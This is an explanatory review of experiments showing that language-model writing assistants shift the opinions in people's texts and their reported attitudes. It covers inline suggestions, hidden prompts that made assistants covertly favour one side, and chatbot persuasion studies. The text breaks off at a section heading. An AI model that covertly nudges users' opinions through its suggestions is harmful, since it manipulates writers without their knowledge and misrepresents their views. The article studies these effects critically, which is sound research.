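# How Language-Model Suggestions Shift What People Write and the Opinions They Express

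## How writing assistants make suggestions, and what experiments measure

A writing assistant is a program that suggests words to someone who is writing. Current assistants are built into e-mail services, word processors and phone keyboards, and they run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. More than a billion people use large language models every week, most often for help with writing, as Abdulhai, White and colleagues note in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). The suggested words can change the opinion a text expresses, and in some experiments the opinion the writer gave afterwards also shifted.

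Most of these experiments study inline suggestions, which a model proposes at the cursor and the writer can accept, ignore or edit. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) calls them the most common way for AI text to enter people's writing today.

### From a pause to a suggestion

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) built a text editor for *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. A woman using it to write a short essay about her favourite festival might type "My favourite festival is Diwali, because" and stop to think. Every half second, the editor sends her unfinished sentence, the essay question and an instruction she never sees to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instruction, called a prompt, tells the model to act as an autocomplete assistant and return at most ten words that fit at the cursor.

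The model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the phrase is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely one. The phrase, perhaps "it brings my whole family together", appears in pale grey after the writer's cursor. If she presses Tab, the words become part of her essay, and she can still rewrite them. If she keeps typing instead, the next request to the model includes her new words. Gao and colleagues required participants to type at least one letter after each acceptance, so that nobody could fill the page by pressing Tab repeatedly.

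The editor logs all of this, and researchers use the log to calculate the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the writer inserts into the text. This rate can be low even when the assistant contributes much of the text. Participants who used Gao and colleagues' editor without any further treatment accepted fewer than 9% of the suggestions, yet the assistant supplied 36% of the characters in their finished essays. The editor showed a new suggestion every half second, so most passed while the writer was typing, and one accepted phrase could add ten words. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the program showed suggestions.

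Designers settle the timing and the filtering in different ways. Gmail's Smart Compose, which Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe in *Gmail Smart Compose*, sent a request at almost every keystroke and had to answer 90% of them in under 60 milliseconds. Its model also received the subject line, the e-mail under reply and the date and time, which is how it could propose "Good evening" at the right hour. It showed only its top candidate, and only when the model's confidence in that candidate passed a threshold. Google then mixed in a small model trained on each user's own sent mail:

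P(final) = α · P(personal) + (1 − α) · P(global)

If the personal model gives a word a probability of 0.5, the general model gives it 0.1, and α is 0.4, the mixture gives it 0.26. In tests on stored e-mails, predictions matched the users' actual words most often when α was about 0.4. Such matches are evidence of prior fit, which is how closely a suggestion agrees with what the writer would have written without it. After the launch, Google also counted clicks on suggestions and found a relative increase of about 6%. Clicks are a different kind of evidence because users click after reading the suggestion.

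The assistants in opinion experiments tend to be slower than Smart Compose. The one in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) waited for a pause of 750 milliseconds, and its text appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing. In the later study by Bhat and colleagues, the pause was typically two seconds. Suggestions this late probably reach many writers while they are deciding what to say next, whereas Smart Compose mostly finished phrases that writers had already started.

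Experimenters can also use the hidden prompt to create a biased assistant, which is instructed to favour one side of a question but looks like any other assistant on the screen. Jakesch and colleagues placed an instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model continued the participant's argument instead, so they inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

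### Three opinions in one piece of writing

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. One resident is mildly against it and would rate his view −1 on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). He begins a post with "The charge would", and the assistant suggests "cut traffic and make the streets safer for children". That seems true enough to him, so he presses Tab, adds a remark about the cost, and posts. Readers rate the view in the post +1. In a survey ten minutes later, he rates his own view 0.

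His prior preference is −1, what he would have said or wanted without a suggestion. His expressed opinion is +1, the position in the finished text. His reported attitude is 0, the position he gives in a survey. The three can change independently. If he had answered −1 in the survey, the post would misrepresent his views, which had not changed. That is a different problem from a change of mind, and a researcher who has only the post cannot tell which one occurred.

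Expressed opinion and reported attitude are fairly easy to collect. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 outside judges label the posts sentence by sentence, and gave the writers a questionnaire after the task. Prior preference is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same person writing the same post for the first time both with and without suggestions. One option is to ask people before they write, but stating a position may commit them to it, so Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end what they had believed at the start. The biased assistant had shifted even those recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals differ from one another).

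Later researchers have mostly accepted the risk of asking for opinions first. In the second of two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues recorded participants' positions before the writing began, according to the Brazilian news agency Folhapress in *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026). In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults first gave their view on political propositions as a rating, as bullet points or as a paragraph. A model turned one of these into a full paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23% of the time. Participants may have left the other paragraphs unchanged because the text fitted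 their opinion or because they did not bother to edit it, and the figure alone cannot distinguish these reasons.

### Control groups, effect sizes and embeddings

Random assignment solves part of this difficulty. Researchers randomly choose who writes with the assistant and who writes without it (the control group), so the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. If 40 of 100 people in the control group defend the congestion charge and 55 of 100 do so in the assisted group, the assistant probably accounts for the extra 15. Researchers can therefore use the control group to estimate the prior preferences of the assisted group as a whole, but not those of any single writer.

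Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation to get a standardized effect size, d. For example, if two averages differ by 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6, d is 0.5. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Experiments usually report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio. If 50 of 100 assisted texts support a policy, the odds of support are 50 to 50, or 1. If 20 of 100 control texts support it, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. Support is 2.5 times as frequent in the assisted texts, but the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning it is four times as frequent.

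To compare whole texts, researchers use a model to turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.531 in the baseline group and 0.462 among people who had first seen a chart of values attributed to the AI, so the second group's essays were less alike. Abdulhai and colleagues compare embeddings of the same essay before and after revision to measure how much the revision changed its meaning. The measure is rough, because an essay for the congestion charge and an essay against it share a topic and much of their vocabulary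 and may well score high. Researchers therefore still need readers or surveys to measure opinions.

### Predictive text before the opinion experiments

The first evidence came from phone keyboards and restaurant reviews. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) began by testing whether an ordinary phrase predictor's suggestions are skewed towards positive or negative sentiment. They trained one on Yelp reviews, with equal numbers at each star rating so that praise would not dominate, but its suggestions were still skewed towards praise. Crowd workers compared phrases predicted at the start of a sentence with the reviewer's own words, and judged the predicted phrase more positive in 164 of 263 comparisons. Single-word predictions showed no clear difference.

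For the main experiment, the researchers built two slanted versions of the program. Each generated 400 candidate phrases, then replaced the most likely ones with phrases more typical of five-star reviews in one version and one-star reviews in the other, as long as the substitute was not much less probable in context. Thirty-eight people each wrote four reviews on their own phones, about restaurants they had chosen and rated beforehand. Everyone used both versions. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" to draw attention to speed and away from content.

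Raters then scored every sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content, and separately for negative content. Positive content averaged 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones (standard deviations 0.67 and 0.61). This difference gives a d of roughly 0.37 and is 77% as large as the difference that one extra star made. Negative content did not differ significantly, possibly because even the "negative" phrases were slightly positive on average.

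Participants also rated each restaurant again after writing. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive phrases and by 0.10 with the negative ones, a difference that was again not significant. The slant therefore appeared in the text but was not detected in the later ratings, although a sample of 38 people could easily miss a small shift. Arnold and colleagues concluded that positive phrases intensify a writer's praise, but nobody wrote without suggestions, so the results fit equally well with the negative phrases having dampened it. In a later pilot study, *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021) used biased suggestions in an inline interface instead of a phone keyboard.

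In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to write captions for twelve photographs each, 1,308 captions in total. Each participant used three keyboards, in an order that varied from person to person. One never showed suggestions and served as the baseline, one always showed three words, and one showed them only when the model's confidence was high. The researchers did not slant the predictions. They counted unpredictable words, meaning those that the model would not have listed among its top three before the writer typed the first letter. They could compute this afterwards for any caption, even one written without suggestions, so they could compare all three keyboards on the same measure.

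Captions contained 6.69 unpredictable words on average without suggestions and 5.55 with them always on. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.68 to 1.60 words. Captions were also shorter with suggestions, at 13.9 words compared with 14.6 without, even though suggestions made words easier to enter. Arnold and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. A writer might accept a suggested "man" instead of typing "hitter" or "baseball player". Or a writer about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and tap it, leaving out "green". They found that 69% of captions typed without suggestions had at least one point where the keyboard would have given the writer a chance to skip a word in this way.

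In the closing survey, participants picked the always-on keyboard as most helpful 206 times and the keyboard without suggestions 20 times. Typing was faster overall with suggestions, though fast typists gained less. Typos remained in 51 of 872 captions written with suggestions and 73 of 436 written without, an odds ratio of 0.31. The program urged 48 participants who ignored the suggestions during practice to repeat the round, which may have increased the average effect on content.

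Neither experiment tested opinions on public issues. A reviewer can check a suggestion against the meal they ate, and a caption writer can check it against the photograph on the screen. Someone writing about the death penalty or social media may have only a half-formed view, which a suggestion could perhaps change more easily, or a settled one, which it could hardly change. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether speech is still free if praising a government takes a few taps and criticising it takes real labour. In 2020, they warned that their new findings might not extend to persuasive writing. Jakesch and colleagues still called the effect on public issues an open question in 2023, when they tested it with 1,506 writers and a biased assistant.

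## Biased autocomplete: effects on the text and on opinions reported afterwards

To test whether a biased assistant affects opinions on a public issue, Jakesch and colleagues built a mock Reddit discussion page with a post asking "Is social media good for society?" They chose this topic because most people can discuss it and opinions on it are mixed but not entrenched. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and each participant replied to the post in at least five sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups: 507 wrote without help, 508 wrote with an assistant biased in favour of social media, and 491 wrote with an assistant biased against it.

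Both assistants ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to take one side. The editor revealed each suggestion letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing, and continued until it had offered at least two sentences. Participants could accept the words one at a time, ask for another suggestion or keep typing.

The instruction worked most of the time. In a sample of the suggestions, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model only finished a sentence the participant had begun, the share supporting the intended side fell to 62%, presumably because the participant's opening words limited what could follow. The researchers had also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on selected examples), but the fine-tuned models did not consistently produce text supporting the intended side.

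The 500 judges labelled 9,223 sentences from the finished posts. Each judge read 25 sentences and marked whether each one argued that social media is good for society, bad for it, both, or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, their labels agreed 84.1% of the time.

### Results in the posts and in the survey

The control group's posts were slightly critical of social media, and its survey answers split almost evenly. Each assistant shifted both measures towards its own side:

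| Group | Critical sentences | Favourable sentences | Survey: not good for society | Survey: good for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in favour | 25% | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| No assistant | 36% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| Assistant against | 53% | 18% | 41% | 26% |

Jakesch and colleagues write that 38% of the control group's sentences were critical, but their chart shows 36%. The chart's figure is more likely to be right, because the four percentages in the written passage add up to 105%.

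The paper describes participants with the favourable assistant as 2.04 times "more likely" than the control group to argue that social media is good, and participants with the critical assistant as 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are odds ratios. The share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to 45%, a factor of 1.6, but the odds rose from 28:72 to 45:55, a factor of about 2.1, which is consistent with 2.04 after allowing for rounding. The share of critical sentences rose from 36% to 53%, a factor of about 1.5, and the odds ratio is 2.0.

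The 95% confidence intervals are 1.83 to 2.30 for the favourable assistant and 1.79 to 2.24 for the critical one. They are about as narrow as if every sentence came from a different person. But the average participant wrote six sentences, and sentences by the same person tend to express similar opinions. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger, though not large enough to put the effect in doubt.

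The researchers also scored each sentence −1 if critical, +1 if favourable and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores. The groups with an assistant differed from the control group by about 0.29. With a standard deviation of 0.58, this gives an effect size (d) of 0.5, which Jakesch and colleagues call large but which is medium by the usual convention. The difference appeared from the first sentence of the posts. Control participants tended to open with positive remarks and end with criticism. Participants with an assistant largely kept that order, but every part of their posts shifted towards the assistant's side.

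Reported attitudes shifted less than half as much as the posts did (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), so some of the change in the posts probably did not reflect a change of view. Still, the survey differences would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001 and p < 0.005). The two groups also shifted in opposite directions, which would not have happened if merely having an assistant had made people more positive or more careless.

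### Convenience as an explanation

Paid participants have a reason to accept whatever the assistant suggests, since doing so lets them finish sooner. If they accepted suggestions without caring about the content, their posts would contain the opinion the assistant favored and reveal little about their own views.

Jakesch and colleagues checked this by tracing each sentence to its origin. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Another 25% were mixed, usually because the participant began the sentence and accepted the model's ending. Only 11.5% came entirely from the model. About one participant in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

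Participants whose views the assistant supported took 15% of their sentences entirely from the model, compared with 8% for those whose views it contradicted. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers classified people by the earlier opinions they recalled afterwards. A writer who accepted many suggestions and changed her mind could have misremembered her earlier opinion and been counted among those who agreed with the assistant from the start.

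These shares rule out wholesale copying by most participants. Although participants typed most sentences themselves, a rough calculation suggests that accepted text could still account for most of the change in expressed opinion. Suppose that 86% of the fully accepted sentences and 62% of the mixed ones were favourable, as in the sample of suggestions, and that 28% of the remaining sentences were favourable, as in the control group. About 43% of all sentences would then be favourable, and the actual figure was 45%. The same calculation for the critical assistant gives about 48% critical sentences, against an actual 53%. The calculation assumes that people accepted a representative sample of the suggestions they saw, which is doubtful because they were so selective.

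The researchers also compared participants by how long they spent writing. Among those who finished in under 160 seconds, the difference from the control group was 0.38 on the scale from −1 to +1. Among those who took four to six minutes, it was 0.20 (d = 0.34). Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but does not fully explain it, since even people with ample time to write five sentences were affected.

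The assistant can change how long a person takes to write, which weakens this comparison. Suppose a woman would need five minutes to write her post alone. With the assistant, she accepts three sentences and finishes in two and a half minutes, so the researchers count her as a fast writer. If she had read the same sentences and rejected them, she might have taken six minutes and been counted as slow. Sorting people by writing time therefore partly sorts them by how much they accepted, and this alone could make the effect look larger among fast writers. In the control group, fast writers are people who type quickly or have little to say. Random assignment made the three full groups comparable, but it did not make the fast or slow writers comparable across groups. A typing test before the task would have measured speed without the assistant's influence.

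The survey result is better evidence than the posts against the explanation that people accept suggestions only for convenience, because pressing Tab saves effort in writing a post but not in answering a later question about one's own opinion.

### Standardized testing and a static list of arguments

According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team soon repeated the experiment on another topic with a similar result. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two larger experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total.

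Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second wrote with inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The third had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. All participants then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics.

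The answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure". On average, people who had used the assistant answered nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. This could mean that everyone moved a little, or that about half the participants moved a full point and the rest didn't move.

The news reports give no standard deviation, so the half-point shift cannot be compared exactly with the 2023 survey result. However, the standard deviation of answers between 1 and 5 cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if half the people answer 1 and the other half answer 5. A half-point shift is therefore a d of at least 0.25, and with a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.2 it would be about 0.4. So the attitude effect was probably larger than the 0.22 and 0.19 that Jakesch and colleagues found.

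Dolan reports that the list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. This suggests that the assistant did more than supply arguments participants had not considered, since reading those arguments in a list should otherwise have worked about as well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a similar result for chatbots. British adults discussed political issues with a model that tried to persuade them, and the conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

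The assistant may have been more effective than the list because people wrote with it, or because they saw its arguments more often and more recently. Participants could skim the list once and forget it, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, until shortly before the survey. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that reads the same arguments at the same moments but cannot use them.

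All the suggestions in this experiment favoured testing, and none of the groups that Dolan describes had a neutral assistant. The experiment alone therefore cannot rule out that any assistant would have made people more favourable to testing. The 2023 results, in which opinions shifted in opposite directions, make this unlikely.

### Opinions measured weeks beforehand

The other experiment had 1,097 participants, and the researchers asked for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The gap reduces the risk that people will remember their earlier answer and stick to it. Asking beforehand also gave the researchers a record of each writer's position before the assistant could influence it, which Jakesch and colleagues lacked.

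Participants wrote about one of four topics, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. According to Folhapress, the researchers gave the assistant a position on each topic: the death penalty should be illegal, people convicted of serious crimes should not be allowed to vote, farmers should grow genetically modified crops, and the United States should continue fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock. The suggestions supported the assigned position even when the participant began by arguing against it. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

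Participants given the assistant shifted from their earlier positions towards the side its suggestions favoured, while the control group showed no significant change. Warnings about the bias did not reduce the shift. A general drift of opinion to the left or right cannot explain it, because the suggestions were liberal on the death penalty and conservative on voting rights.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected weaker effects on people with very strong views, particularly on matters of identity or morality. Yet people who started from extreme positions also changed significantly, as Folhapress reports. This change could reflect chance variation in survey answers. People who choose 1 or 5 on one occasion tend to choose something more moderate on the next, even if nothing has happened in between, and someone who starts at the extreme opposite to the assistant can only stay put or move towards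 it. The stable average in the control group does not rule this out, because movements inward from the two ends would cancel out. The appropriate comparison is with people in the control group who started from the same extreme.

### Writers who accepted nothing

According to Folhapress, 30.8% of participants with an assistant in the testing experiment and 35.3% in the four-topic experiment accepted none of its suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* and Science News both report that attitudes shifted among such people too. If this is right, rejecting every suggestion does little to prevent the shift.

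The news reports do not clearly separate a weak claim, that the average opinion shifted even when people who accepted no suggestions were included, from a stronger one, that those people's own opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Taken literally, this could mean only the weak claim, which would be true even if those people had not changed their opinions at all. The other 69% would then need to have shifted by about 0.7 points on average to produce the overall shift of half a point. Dolan's own account makes the stronger claim.

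The stronger version has a selection problem. The researchers randomly assigned who had an assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Those who accepted none may differ from the rest in their opinions, their confidence as writers or their interest in the topic. The control group includes similar people, but they can't be identified because they never had a suggestion to reject.

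Suppose the control group's average answer on testing is 3.0, but the 31% who would reject every suggestion average 3.3, because people with a well-developed case for testing don't need help, and the others average about 2.87. If everyone were then given an assistant that had no effect, the people who rejected every suggestion would still average 3.3. Comparing them with the whole control group would show a shift of 0.3, even though no one's opinion had changed.

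The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If opponents of testing were also more likely to reject every suggestion, the people who accepted nothing would have started further from the assistant's position than the average control participant, and the comparison would understate the effect on them. The four-topic experiment is more helpful here because the researchers could compare each person's answer with their earlier one. This removes differences in people's starting opinions, but not in how those opinions would have changed without the suggestions.

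A participant can also read a suggestion without accepting it, then type the same argument in her own words. In a log that counts only insertions, she would seem to have resisted the assistant. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after accounting for accepted text.

Two comparisons would therefore be more informative than this subgroup. Researchers could randomly give some participants an editor that displays suggestions but can't insert them, and compare their attitudes with the control group's. They could also randomly vary whether those participants write about the same issue or an unrelated one, to see whether reading a suggestion is enough or people must also write about the subject. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that exposure matters, since there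 is more than one sign of it, but how much it matters when people don't accept the suggestions is unknown.

### Demand effects

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and it is a concern when people read one-sided text and then answer a question about the same issue.

Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking the main survey question immediately after the writing task, and later asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most mentioned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. About 14% said it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

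Demand effects probably contributed little to the shift, although the 14% figure does not prove this by itself. With "no" scored as −1 and "yes" as +1, the favourable assistant raised the average survey answer by 0.18, from 0.02 to 0.20. If the 14% who guessed had all moved one full step towards the assistant, for example from neutral to "yes", the average would have risen by 0.14, which is most of the shift. But each of them would have had to notice which side the assistant favoured and then decide to go along with it, and most participants noticed no bias.

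The later experiments guard better against participants answering to please the researchers. Unrelated questions in the survey made the purpose harder to guess, and participants first gave their opinions weeks before they were asked again. For the group that read a static list of arguments for standardized testing, the list was a fairly plain clue to what the researchers were interested in. If people were mainly trying to please, the list should have shifted answers at least as much as the assistant did.

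Participants may also have wanted their survey answers to be consistent with the essay they had just written, even if they weren't thinking about the researchers. Their reported attitudes would then be sincere at that moment, but might depend on the essay being fresh in their minds.

### Strong bias and neutral assistants

In both studies, the researchers made the assistants as one-sided as they could, or nearly so. Jakesch and colleagues say that they wanted to explore the technology's potential, including for abuse, and Bhat and colleagues describe the assistant as an "analytic extreme". In an ordinary e-mail program, suggestions on a public issue will usually be less definite and will vary by chance. Neither team varied the strength of the bias, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of a slight bias, such as that of an assistant that favours one side 55% of the time.

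Jakesch and colleagues point out that their design could also underestimate the influence of everyday assistants. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas people use the assistants in their e-mail and word processors every day, and millions may use the same model.

Unlike the opinion studies, *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on gender stereotypes, compared a biased assistant with a neutral one. In a computer laboratory, 123 students wrote a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a model instructed to ignore gender, and some with a model instructed to suggest stereotypically male or female careers. Students using a model sent it three to fifteen requests through a separate interface,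 so the suggestions were not inline.

The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find the share of sentences describing independent, goal-directed behaviour. Without AI, this share was 0.117 higher in essays about men than in essays about women. With the biased model the gap was 0.242, and with the neutral model it was 0.032, too small to distinguish from zero. An assistant alone evidently did not strengthen the stereotype, and the neutral model may even have weakened it. The gap was 0.343 in essays that the biased model wrote by itself, so the students absorbed only part of its bias. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether the students' own beliefs about men and women had changed.

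An earlier study by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no gender bias in reviews that students wrote in German with a model's help. But as Hossain and colleagues point out, the model's suggestions had no measurable gender bias either, so the students had none to pick up from them. This result therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect from a biased assistant.

### Replications and weaker results

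Experiments on several topics now show an attitude shift, but they come largely from the same researchers. Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 paper also wrote the 2026 article, which has six authors, and Bhat and colleagues used the 2023 data. The experiments may therefore share unnoticed design features, such as the editor, the style of the prompts and the use of Prolific, though the overlap does not make the results wrong.

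The closest independent evidence, from a team at the University of Michigan, is mixed. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program the team built to help people write a story about their own life after a public failure. The program asks for personal details, invents an opening scene and offers inline suggestions as the participant continues the story. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts in research training. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. One comparison group used the same program to write about an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. This is a stricter comparison than writing without help, because both groups wrote with an assistant.

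Compared with the unrelated writing, the satellite story raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations. The story about medical care raised support for science funding by only 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.24), so there may have been no effect. The estimate was 0.21 among people who said they knew little about science funding and close to zero among the rest.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions were more settled on science funding than on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the preceding two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's answers about it (3.9%, compared with 0.7%). But the researchers did not manipulate how settled opinions were, and they used different questions in the two experiments. The story about medical care also included a specific claim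 that people could dispute, and some participants found a 14-month wait implausible.

This program differs from a biased assistant in important ways. Participants knew the general scenario beforehand, and the personal details, the opening scene and the suggestions came together, so it is impossible to tell how much the suggestions contributed. The amount of AI text that participants accepted had practically no relation to their attitudes afterwards, a result that bears on the people in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues who accepted nothing. As in those experiments, participants chose how much to accept, so this correlation doesn't show what effect accepting text has. It does count against a simple account in which attitudes shift in proportion to the number of accepted words.

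The researchers picked the 2023 topic for its lack of entrenched views, which would make an effect easier to find if settled opinions are harder to move. The shifts on the death penalty and voting rights suggest that the influence extends to more divisive issues. A breakdown by topic would show whether all four topics contributed equally to the average or whether less familiar ones, such as fracking, accounted for most of it.

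### How long the shift lasts

Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes in the same session as the writing, as did Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The four-topic experiment also measured attitudes weeks beforehand, which shows people's starting views but not their views a week after writing.

Jakesch and colleagues call the shift "likely transient". For ethical reasons, they contacted the participants again, explained the bias and offered a balanced overview of the arguments. In total, 1,469 people from the main experiment and the pilot studies went through this overview. After that, further surveys of the same people could not have shown how long the original shift would have lasted. In 2023 the team was investigating how long the effect lasts, according to AIhub. The question was still open in 2026, and Renato Vicente, a researcher at the University of São Paulo who was not involved in the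 study, told Folhapress that the experiments establish at least a short-term influence.

Chatbot studies give some idea of how long the effects might last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The decline was larger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at follow-up, about 15% of its original size.

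The effects of biased suggestions might last longer than those of a nine-minute debate, because people may hold on to an argument they believe is their own. Or they might fade sooner, because a few phrases in grey type leave less of an impression.

If the chatbot figures did apply, the 2023 survey effect of d = 0.22 would shrink to between 0.03 and 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.09, an experimenter needs roughly 2,000 people in each group, and for a d of 0.03, more than 15,000. The groups in the 2023 experiment had about 500 people each, so a follow-up of that size could easily find no effect even if part of the shift remained.

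How long the shift in opinion lasts matters for the political conclusions people draw from this research. Mor Naaman, an author of both studies, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For a biased assistant to do that, the shift would have to last until the vote and be large enough to change which candidate people choose. Repeated use might renew the shift, or people might get used to the suggestions and give them less attention. An experiment to test this would have to give people the same assistant for weeks and survey them again some time after they stopped using it.

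## Changes of meaning when the assistant is not told to take a side

In the experiments with biased assistants, a hidden instruction determined which side the suggestions favoured. People who write with an ordinary chatbot give it no such instruction. They ask it for arguments, have it write whole passages or give it a finished draft to improve. If the opinion in the text still changes, the cause must be the model's own tendencies or how people use it. Abdulhai and colleagues studied both writing with a model and editing by a model.

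### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to a chat window running GPT-4o-mini, which they could use however they liked. In the group with access, 28 people used the model lightly or not at all. They estimated that it had produced less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs were consistent with this. Twelve of them refused to let it generate any of the essay. The other 27 people in the group relied on it heavily.

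GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so the difference in percentage points depends on how common neutral essays were in the control group. Because the control group was 1.67 times as large as the heavy-use group, the two must have produced about the same number of neutral essays. If the reported test (t = 2.44) compared neutral essays with all the others, each group produced about 19, or roughly 42% of the control essays and 70% of the heavy users' essays.

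Heavy users also rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group did (t = 5.80, d about 1.4) and as somewhat less creative (t = 2.11, d about 0.5). Yet they reported about as much satisfaction with the result and about as much struggle in writing it. With groups this small, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

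The researchers also turned the essays into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The control essays were widely scattered, and the light users' essays lay among them. The heavy users' essays clustered tightly in an area with no control essays. They contained about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and cited statistics and expert opinion more often. Some of the distance on the plot may therefore reflect style and type of argument rather than a different answer to the question.

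### People who choose to rely on the model

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that essays written with heavy use of the model do not convey the writers' actual opinions. The study's design can't establish this, because the researchers randomized access to the model but let participants decide how much to use it. Someone who has never thought about the question may ask the model to write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. The results for writers who accepted no suggestions have the same selection problem.

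Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the study is probably too small for that comparison to be reliable. Suppose 42% of the light users' essays were neutral, the same share as in the reconstruction for the control group. About 56% of all essays in the group with access would then be neutral, 14 percentage points more than in the control group. With 100 participants, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

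The study measured the opinions participants expressed, but not the opinions they already held. The fixed questions in its questionnaires covered participants' confidence as writers and their attitudes to AI, but not whether they themselves thought money leads to happiness. An open question at the end invited them to comment on how well the essay reflected their views.

The division into light and heavy use is also imprecise, because light use can change meaning too. One light user pasted in a draft claiming that "money is not needed for happiness" and asked for help with clarity. After two rounds of feedback from the model, the claim had become that money is "not strictly necessary". The change is small, since the draft was already fairly balanced, but it occurred in an essay that the user had mostly written.

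A similar selection problem affects the team's analysis of peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a human and one that detection software attributed to a model. The model-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The difference is 7%, although the researchers describe it as 10% in one place and as a full point in another. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so the quality of the papers can't explain the gap. But reviewers who leave the writing to a model may be more lenient, or may have read the paper less closely.

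### Editing essays from 2021
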